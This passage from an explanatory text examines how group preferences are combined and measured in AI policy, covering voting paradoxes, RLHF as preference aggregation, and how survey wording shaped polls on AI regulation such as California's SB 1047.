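Judgements other than rankings can also be hard to combine. Suppose a regulator asks a panel of three experts whether a company must withhold a new model. They all accept that it must if two conditions hold: the model is dangerous, and the law requires companies to withhold dangerous models.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Must companies withhold dangerous models? | Must the company withhold this one? |
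|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clarke | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a whole class of procedures, not just majority voting, faces a conflict like the one Arrow found.

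The panel can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, and so order the company to withhold the model against the judgement of two of its three members. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and let the company go ahead, but then it can't publish a majority opinion that explains why. A regulator whose decisions go to court may need the reasons more than agreement on the outcome. A one-off emergency committee might sensibly vote only on the conclusion.

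The same gap can appear in polls. A pollster might find that most people think advanced models are dangerous and that most people want companies to withhold dangerous models. An advocate who concluded from these results that the public supports withholding a particular advanced model would be making the panel's mistake, because the people who hold both views may be a minority.

### Controlling the agenda and answering strategically

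An AI bill usually deals with several issues at once, which gives the chair who sets the agenda even more power. Suppose three equal parties have to decide how many months of testing a model needs and what percentage of its revenue a company is fined for skipping it. The Red party's ideal is 3 months and 4%, the Green party's is 9 months and 4%, and the Blue party's is 6 months and 10%. Each party prefers packages closer to its ideal and counts one month as equal to one percentage point. Current law requires 6 months of testing and sets a fine of 6%. The chair proposes three changes, one after another.

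| Package | Distance from Red's ideal | From Green's | From Blue's | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 6% (current law) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| 4 months, 7% | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | Red and Blue |
| 9 months, 9% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | Green and Blue |
| 9 months, no fine | 7.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | Red and Green |

Each change wins by two parties to one, yet all three parties end up further from their ideal than they started. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters judge packages by distance from their ideal, and every package would lose a majority vote to some other, then a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, including one that every voter likes less.

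In practice, a chair needs voters who don't see where the votes are heading, and the power to end the voting when it suits her. In this example, a single motion to return to the current law would pass unanimously. Many parliaments also limit who can propose changes and how often. These limits prevent some of the shifting from one policy to another, but they also make the outcome depend more on who wrote the rules of procedure.

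Voters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In the five-member committee, licensing beat liability by 8 points to 7 when everyone voted honestly. If the two members who prefer liability falsely ranked licensing last, liability would win by 7 to 6. If only one of them did so, the two options would tie, which she would still prefer to a win for licensing.

In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on methods that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, the method is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a person get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Someone in a telephone poll of 1,000 people has little influence and doesn't know how the others will answer. Baker, on the expert panel, is much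 better placed to gain by misreporting. If the panel votes on the premises, Baker can keep the company from having to withhold its model by claiming to think the model harmless.

### The escapes and their price

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when people's rankings are *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be arranged in one line, the same for everyone, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line. Choosing the median favourite also removes the incentive to lie, so single-peakedness avoids Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result as well as Arrow's.

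Licensing, liability and voluntary standards seem to form a natural line from strict to lenient. The rankings of Groups 1 and 2 fit this line, but Group 3 ranks both ends above the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking that no other line works either. A quick way is to look at each group's last choice, because when preferences are single-peaked on a line of three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the cycle, each option is some group's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

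Discussion may make the public's preferences more single-peaked. People who argue about energy, for example, may come to see that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can then agree that the choice is between cost and pollution, even if they disagree about which option is best. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea with nine *deliberative polls*, in which researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issues and question experts. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven.

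For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded what share it fitted. After discussion, the share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention and 12 on moderately familiar ones, but didn't rise on the three most prominent issues. The average increase was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that participants were learning and not just copying politicians they liked. Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell slightly.

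These results are encouraging, but they may apply less well to AI. The largest gain was on sharing tax revenue between towns, where the options ran in order from no sharing to compulsory sharing. The options in a debate about AI may not fit on a single scale, because people disagree about jobs, national security and who should regulate, as well as how strict the rules should be. AI is also becoming more prominent, and the gains were smallest on prominent issues. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy also used computer simulations to argue that the usual view of deliberation as a protection against cycles needs qualifying.

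Single-peakedness also worries value pluralists, because it requires everyone's ranking to fit one line and they expect several values to matter. If a moderator gets a group to treat AI policy as a choice between safety and innovation, a participant who cares most about fairness to artists may have to leave that concern out. The group would avoid a cycle by considering fewer of its members' values.

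Another way to avoid the problem is to ask how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone in a group scores the three policies on the same scale, from 0 to 10.

| | Licensing | Liability | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now licensing wins. Scores like these are *cardinal utilities*, numbers that measure how much better one option is than another. Arrow refused to use them because adding them up assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's. If the members of Group 2 feel everything 1.5 times as strongly as the others, their scores should be 0, 15 and 4.5, and liability wins by 23 to 19. We couldn't learn this from Group 2's choices, because multiplying all their scores by 1.5 wouldn't change any of those choices.

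Arrow's objection is strong against precise totals like 19 and 18 but weaker against rough comparisons, which people make all the time. Most people would agree that a translator who loses her livelihood to AI loses more than someone who waits a month for a better chatbot. But an official who adds up scores has to decide how much one person's losses count against another's, as well as how to weigh the values themselves.

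### A poll without a cycle

List and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that majority cycles are rare in practice, though they add that the field hasn't fully accepted this. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, allows a small test because it asked voters to compare three policies in pairs. It surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in online panels and weighted the answers to match the population. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points.

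| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% | 20% |

Mandatory standards beat both alternatives, so there was a clear winner and no cycle. Black's condition helps explain why. The policies can be ordered from no regulation through standards to a ban, and only people who rank standards last violate the condition. At most 8% of people could have ranked them last, because only 8% said they preferred no regulation to standards.

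The institute also asked about local data centres. Voters preferred a data centre with AI rules to a ban by 47% to 38%, and a ban to a data centre without AI rules by 57% to 21%. They also preferred a data centre with rules to one without by 73% to 6%, so again there was no cycle. But support for the ban was 38% when the alternative was a data centre with rules, and 57% when it was one without. A pollster who asked only one of the two questions about a ban could honestly report either that most voters want to ban local data centres or that most of those with a view don't. Choosing which pair to ask about is a mild form of agenda control.

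The wording of the questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) limits how much the result proves. The ban was temporary and applied only to systems more powerful than today's. The standards option was hard to object to, since it required companies to adopt unspecified "safety measures and security standards", including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The printed questions contain no argument against standards, although the institute's report describes them as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Other questions in the same poll did give both sides, and majorities still favoured oversight, so the lead probably doesn't depend on leaving that argument out.

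The more serious limitation is the breadth of the options. The three comparisons didn't include licensing or liability, and they didn't measure how much anyone cared. A voter who chose mandatory standards might have been imagining a permit, an annual audit or a right to sue. Once a legislator has to choose between those, the 78% could split, and a cycle could appear among versions of the winning policy. The poll is good evidence that voters can rank three general approaches to AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they could rank specific bills.

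### Training models on many people's judgements

AI companies face a similar problem when they train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a program learns from those comparisons how to score answers. The company then trains the model to give answers that score highly. People disagree about which answers are better, so the program also combines their preferences, even if the company doesn't think of this as voting.

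*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard program for learning from people's comparisons of AI answers can act as a voting method. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be why AI answers can seem bland.

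It also has the Borda count's weaknesses. Suppose the honest five-member vote included a slightly reworded copy of the liability bill, and everyone ranked the copy just below the original. With four options, voters give 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Licensing won by 8 to 7 without the copy, but liability now wins by 12 to 11. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect which answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded groups, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

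Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose a quarter of users badly need a chatbot to give detailed medical answers, which are worth 1 to them, while cautious answers are worth 0. For everyone else, detailed answers are worth 0.4 and cautious ones 0.6. Detailed answers are worth more on average, at 0.55 compared with 0.45. But under a standard model of how people choose, with a typical amount of randomness, the cautious answer can win about 55% of comparisons, because the users who slightly prefer it outnumber those who strongly prefer the detailed one.

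Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad this can get. They define a training method's *distortion* as the best average utility any model could provide divided by the average utility that the method's model provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the probability that someone prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is

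1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where *u* is the person's utility and β measures how reliably she picks the answer she likes more. (The medical example uses β = 5.)

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so any method a company uses would deliver only about 40% of the attainable average utility for some possible populations. More data wouldn't help, because populations with different utilities can produce the same comparisons.

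An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback essentially achieves this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average when the two are compared. In a majority cycle like the one over AI regulation, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. This is reasonable for a chatbot that answers a question thousands of times, but a parliament has to choose one law.

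Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF did worse, with a distortion of at least about β even in the simplest setting. In practice, companies also keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint the distortion could grow exponentially with β. It might even have no limit, depending on how the company picks pairs of answers to compare.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. It studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. When they differ, the loss also grows with the mismatch, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.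 The paper shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier one and refines its result without overturning it. Companies can reduce the danger by collecting comparisons of answers that their own model is likely to give.

Neither paper removes Arrow's objection. Averaging utilities between 0 and 1 assumes that a given value means the same for everyone, and a good average can hide large losses for a small group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once.

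In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed choosing a model by its effects on people. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, such as how many years of life a kidney patient gains. A model's *impact* is how much more or less of each feature its decisions deliver, on average, than choosing at random would. A person's gain or loss is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature. A designer can therefore look for the impact with the highest total welfare, and can also limit how much any person or group may lose.

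The same approach yields training methods that nobody can manipulate by lying. One lets people vote on each decision separately. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result does not apply to it because it uses chance. To stop people from exaggerating, voting on each decision ignores how strongly they prefer an option, so the few users who badly need detailed medical answers would lose again.

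Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utility is the sum of the values of separate decisions, which excludes priorities about the whole rule, such as Ruth's wish that both Ana and Ben get something. A limit on harm protects a minority only if someone has decided how much harm is too much.

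## Stated opinion: what a survey answer measures

Arrow's theorem takes people's preferences as given, and so does a legislator who reads that 86% of adults want safety standards for AI. Survey researchers have debated since the 1960s whether most people have definite preferences before a pollster asks about them.

### Rival accounts of an answer

On the simplest account, a survey measures attitudes that people already hold. When a pollster asks Ruth about AI regulation, for example, she would recall her attitude from memory and report it. A different answer next year would mean that she had changed her mind.

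The American political scientist Philip Converse challenged this account in 1964, using a study that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive surveys, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

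Converse concluded that some people had a firm view that never changed, while the rest had no view and picked a side more or less at random. An answer made up on the spot like this is a *non-attitude*. If the people without a view split evenly, half of them will repeat their answer by chance when asked again. If 65% of the public gave the same answer twice, that would mean only 30% had a view (30 + 70/2 = 65). The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under 20% of the public had a real view on it. The model fitted other questions less well, and people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

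Critics such as Christopher Achen replied in the 1970s that people with stable attitudes can still give unstable answers because survey questions are vague. A respondent may know what she thinks about regulation but not whether that counts as "somewhat" or "strongly" supporting it. If so, researchers can correct for the error statistically and recover the underlying attitude. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) objected that this error makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and that nobody had explained what it consists of.

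John Zaller's own theory, which he also set out in a 1992 book, is that most people have conflicting *considerations* about most issues, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. When a pollster calls, they average the considerations that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. If a pollster reaches Ruth just after her chatbot has helped her win a dispute with an insurer, she might say that the government regulates AI enough. A week later, after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, she might ask for more regulation. Both answers would be sincere, and neither would be her "true" attitude.

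Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with interviews from May and June 1987 about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters expressed some conflict or ambivalence. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. It is hard to believe that this teacher was guessing, as Converse's model implies, or had one fixed attitude that the question failed to capture.

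The theory also explains why earlier questions can change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The first question presumably made them think about treating both sides alike.

None of this proves that considerations cause answers, since people who explain an answer may be inventing reasons to fit it. Zaller later acknowledged that his book had overlooked some attitudes that politicians find harder to shape, including those of people who care about one issue. But his account fits well with value pluralism, because someone with several values and no fixed way to weigh them against each other could easily give different answers on different days.

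### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. A third gave a firm opinion, as the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) recounts. Only about one in ten gave an opinion when interviewers first gave them the chance to say they had none.

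YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it, and that men were twice as likely as women to have an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010) also found, in *Fictitious issues revisited*, that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that didn't exist.

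People asked about an imaginary law could not have had a stored attitude to it, so their answers are non-attitudes if any answers are. Some answers may still have had meaning, since a person who guessed that the law gave officials more power could have been expressing a real dislike of officials. Most people declined to answer, even when they weren't offered that option.

Some people give opinions on AI policy with very little information about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. In the summer survey, 19% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month had heard, read or seen nothing about it. Yet only 2% of these non-users were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. So about one in six non-users must have given an opinion on regulating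 a technology they said they had heard, read or seen nothing about.

In the whole sample, only 5% had heard nothing about AI, far too few to explain why 68% said "too little". The public seems less sure about the details. In the spring survey, 33% didn't know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. This contrast may come partly from how prominently each question offered "not sure".

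### Whether the errors cancel

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion can be sensible even if many individual answers are not, because random errors cancel in a large sample. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about a licensing law for AI. Only 300 have a view, and they favour the law by 200 to 100. The other 700 answer at random, about 350 on each side. The poll then shows 550 to 450 in favour. It correctly shows which side most people with a view support, but it understates their support for the law as 55% when it is 67%.

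This works only if the errors are random. Suppose the question mentions fines for small firms, which leads 60% of the 700 to say no. The law now loses by 520 to 480. Polling more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus found that ignorance does produce systematic errors. They compared poorly informed people with well-informed people from similar backgrounds, and estimated how the public would answer if everyone knew as much as the best informed. In a 1996 study of American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Bartels found that sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Two years later, Althaus found significant distortions in policy opinions too, partly because some social groups know more about politics than others. Both assumed that poorly informed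 people who learned more would think like well-informed people from the same background. Deliberative polls can test this more directly, by informing people and then asking for their opinions again.

Page and Shapiro also pointed out that collective opinion is usually stable, and this was true of some opinions about AI in 2026. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys.

| | February–March | June–July | Correlation between a person's two answers |
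|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | Not published |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | 0.64 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | 0.55 |

The first two changes are within sampling error. They suggest that nothing in those months moved people strongly in one direction, and that another pollster who asked the same question would probably get a similar result. But stable totals don't prove that individuals have stable views. If everyone had answered at random, with a 68% chance of saying "too little" each time, both totals would have been close to 68%, but only about 56% of people would have given the same answer twice (0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56). Stable totals also don't rule out bias, because a slanted question would skew both results in the same way.

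The correlations are better evidence about individuals. A correlation of 0 would mean that people's first answers didn't help predict their second, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Views on AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64, almost as high as people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month (0.66). That is hard to reconcile with most people answering at random. The 0.64 figure leaves out about 150 people, presumably because they were unsure at least once, so it makes opinion look somewhat steadier than it was. Annenberg published no such correlation for the question about regulation, the one that matters most to a legislator.

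Opposition to local data centres rose by almost 12 points, and by about as much among the people who answered both times. Random answers wouldn't shift so consistently in one direction, so many people must have changed their minds.

### Which AI people have in mind

People with firm views can still disagree about what a survey question means. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes two American polls in 2025 that appeared to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% thought the reverse. Pew found that 50% were concerned and 10% were excited.

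Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", while Pew asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In Pew Research Center's (2023) wording, respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The third answer probably accounts for most of the 40% missing from the comparison. Ruth could tell Ipsos that her chatbot does more good than harm, and tell Pew that the spread of AI worries her more than it excites her, without contradicting herself.

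On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Their answers varied with whose benefits and losses they had considered.

| What respondents considered | Share of sample | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
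|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven overstated its finding when it concluded that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interview came after the question, so people who had already disagreed may have mentioned job losses to justify their answer. People who dislike AI may also be more inclined to think about society. The overall result, 50% to 20%, is far from the near tie that Ipsos found, perhaps because the samples or the answer options differed. The study is good evidence that people interpret the question differently, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between Ipsos and Pew.

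AI interviewers can also change the opinions they are supposed to explore. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to surveys with or without an AI interviewer. The topics were immigration and tariffs. People who discussed immigration with the interviewer before answering were more willing to let undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. The interviewer had no such effect on opinions about tariffs.

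Other people answered first and then explained themselves to the AI. When the survey repeated the questions later, they were more likely to have changed their answer than people who had explained nothing, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their answers also became slightly more extreme. These results fit Zaller's theory, because a person who has just spent several minutes giving reasons has more considerations in mind. The interviews drew out more reasons than a simple "why?" did, but they may also have helped create the opinions people were explaining.

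The name of the technology may be about to change as well. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes an effort by the president and technology executives to promote the label "SI", for superintelligence. If pollsters adopt it, they will need to keep asking half their sample about "AI" to find out whether any rise in approval means people have changed their minds or are just reacting to a new word.

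### How far a few sentences move people

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how much one paragraph can change opinions about AI. They recruited 2,142 Americans online and gave each a hopeful text, a gloomy text or no text. The hopeful text said AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The gloomy text said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

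People then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing were slightly optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, with an average of 8.5. The hopeful text raised the average by 21 points and the gloomy one lowered it by 29. It made little difference whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist.

Opinions on regulation moved much less. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies averaged 42 among people who had read nothing. It rose by 5 points after the gloomy text and fell by 4 after the hopeful one, though the fall was small enough to be chance. Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after the hopeful text. That text was about buildings, so it was more relevant to the subsidy than to the regulation, and probably few people had thought about such subsidies before.

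Not all of this movement is manipulation. The two texts contained different facts, and someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity has a reason to think worse of its effect on the environment. Whichever text they read, readers rated themselves as less informed than people who had read nothing, perhaps because they had noticed how much they didn't know. They answered within minutes of reading, so the experiment can't show whether the effects last.

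In other cases wording hardly matters. In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 Americans one of three questions about the pause. When the question included no arguments, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when it included the leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also included the critics' reply that AI research could bring enormous benefits.

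With only about 330 people per version, the test could have missed a real difference of about 7 points, but it does make a large effect unlikely. YouGov also removed or moved earlier questions that might have made people more afraid of AI, and the share of people at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race stayed at 46%.

However, the second version had received 69% support in a larger YouGov poll a few days earlier. The same wording produced results 8 points apart, twice the largest gap between the three versions. The leaders' letter was no longer fresh news by the second poll, and different questions came before the one about a pause. Either change could have lowered support.

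### The polls on California's SB 1047

Wording mattered far more in 2024, when California was considering a bill that few people could have known in detail. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have let the state sue a company that ignored its plan or fell short of industry best practice, if the company's model caused serious harm or was about to.

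Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both publicised polls. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions. It also gave them arguments from both sides.

In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that described the bill very differently. Just before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state. The question, reproduced in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), included no argument for the bill. It stated that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them.

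AIPI then wrote a poll with an opponent of SB1047, Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording, which mentioned audits, a new state board and possible lawsuits, as well as both sides' arguments. The University of Southern California (USC) polled people about the bill after the legislature had passed it.

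| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 62% | 25% |
| USC, after the bill passed | 57% | 15% |

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came from the language of the bill. The bill did include penalties, but a startup could face them only if it spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. People who answered the Chamber's question were therefore judging a law very different from the real one. Dislike of a new regulator can't fully explain their opposition, because the joint poll also mentioned a new state board and still found a large majority in favour. The bill's allies also had polling that favoured their side. A poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, found 77% support.

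The joint poll is the most persuasive because someone from each side helped to write it. Even in that poll, the bill's lead shrank as the questionnaire went on. After reading more arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. After learning which public figures supported the bill, such as Elon Musk, and which opposed it, such as Nancy Pelosi, people split 48% to 33%. These later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Most Californians seem to have leaned towards the bill when they read a fair description of it, but the size of its lead depended on what else they had just read.

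Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether companies were using them in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom could not tell from the joint poll whether the 62% who supported SB 1047 would be content with the weaker law or think it a poor substitute.

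## Opinions when the cost is part of the question

Newsom would have learned more if pollsters had asked Californians whether they would accept slower product launches in exchange for outside audits. This is a *trade-off question*, one that states what people would have to give up. Without one, a poll can show that people agree with a principle, but not how much they would give up for it.

### Ratings, rankings, prices and budgets

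Suppose a pollster asks Ruth and her neighbour to rate the importance of 20 goals for AI. As in the AP-NORC poll, both can call every goal very important, even if Ruth would wait two years for a safer chatbot and her neighbour wouldn't wait a week. Ratings can identify goals that hardly anyone cares about, but they can't show this difference between Ruth and her neighbour.

If the pollster asks Ruth to rank the goals, she has to put some above others. A ranking of 20 goals compares 190 pairs, though few people could rank that many goals carefully. A ranking also gives only the order, so Ruth might put protecting children first and cheap chatbots second whether she cares much more about the first or only slightly more.

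In a trade-off question, a pollster describes a policy's drawback and asks whether the respondent would accept it. If Ruth supports safety tests that delay new models by six months, she thinks the tests are worth at least that delay. The pollster can find the limit by varying the delay. If 80% of people accept one month, 60% accept six months and 40% accept two years, majority support ends somewhere between six months and two years, a range that a legislator can use. Poll questions about AI, including Quinnipiac's, seldom specify the size of the drawback.

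The pollster could also give Ruth 100 points to divide among the goals. Her answer would show how far apart her priorities are, and she couldn't favour everything. But it would show where she wants the next point to go, which may not be the goal she values most. Ruth cares more about clean water than about chatbots, yet she might spend nothing on it because her tap water is already clean. Some rules, such as a ban on AI in hiring, also have no obvious price in points. (A later section covers a budget task from Google DeepMind.)

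### What Americans would give up

Fathom's *AI Governance* compares several of these formats. Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered them with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between competing positions.

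When people were asked without any mention of cost, 90% rated child safety "very important", but only 43% said the same of community input in decisions about AI, and 36% of public AI infrastructure built by the government. The figure for community input is awkward for campaigners like Bores, who want the public to demand a say.

When the questions did name a cost, 87% still thought accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% thought the same of verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom concludes that support barely moved, but these questions were an easy test. Companies would bear the liability, which people who want them to answer for the harm they cause may see as a benefit. Slower innovation is more clearly a cost, but the question didn't say how much slower. People also judged the statements one at a time, so they could accept every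 cost. Both figures include people who thought the principle only somewhat important, so they can't be compared directly with the 90% for child safety.

The choices between competing positions divided people much more.

| More popular position | Share | Less popular position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that work keeps its meaning and provides security | 66% | Let market forces decide | 23% |
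| Actively support workers | 59% | Let the market adapt | 32% |
| Share decisions about AI | 53% | Leave them to companies | 35% |
| Public AI infrastructure | 50% | Private companies | 37% |
| International coordination on AGI | 49% | Full US control of its own AI | 41% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Even on child safety, Fathom found the public split between requiring companies to verify that a product is safe for children before launch and letting them launch sooner while monitoring it. A legislator who knew only about the 90% would probably have expected a large majority to favor checks before launch.

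In the survey, 83% of respondents supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better, when asked without mention of a trade-off. Only 47% supported international coordination to manage the slowdown, and that fell to 34% when they were told the United States would have to cede some control. So at least 49% of Americans (83 − 34) want a slowdown but don't support one coordinated on those terms. Some may want the United States to slow down alone, and others may not have thought about how a slowdown would work.

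The 34% doesn't contradict the 49% who chose coordination in the table, because the questions were different. Someone who dislikes ceding control may decline to support coordination when asked about it alone, but still prefer it to full US control if those are the only two options. The 34% is the better guide to whether Americans would welcome a treaty, though the 49–41 split would be more relevant if the only alternative were full US control.

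Fathom also asked whom people trust to make sure AI has proper guardrails. Independent experts came first with 71%, followed by tech companies (61%), federal agencies (51%) and elected officials (37%). Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that in Fathom's previous survey, 55% trusted experts, 50% tech companies and 42% federal agencies. These figures rose by 9 to 16 points within months, and a change in the questions or the sample seems a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in trust across all three groups.

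The ranking is more reliable than the levels of trust. Experts also came first when Navigator limited people to three choices. But Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with 61% trusting tech companies. People may think better of companies than of the executives who run them, and the Hugging Face attack happened between the two polls. Fathom also has a stake in the result because it wants outside experts to have a meaningful role in oversight. It published its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification of AI products.

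### Packages of rules in seven countries

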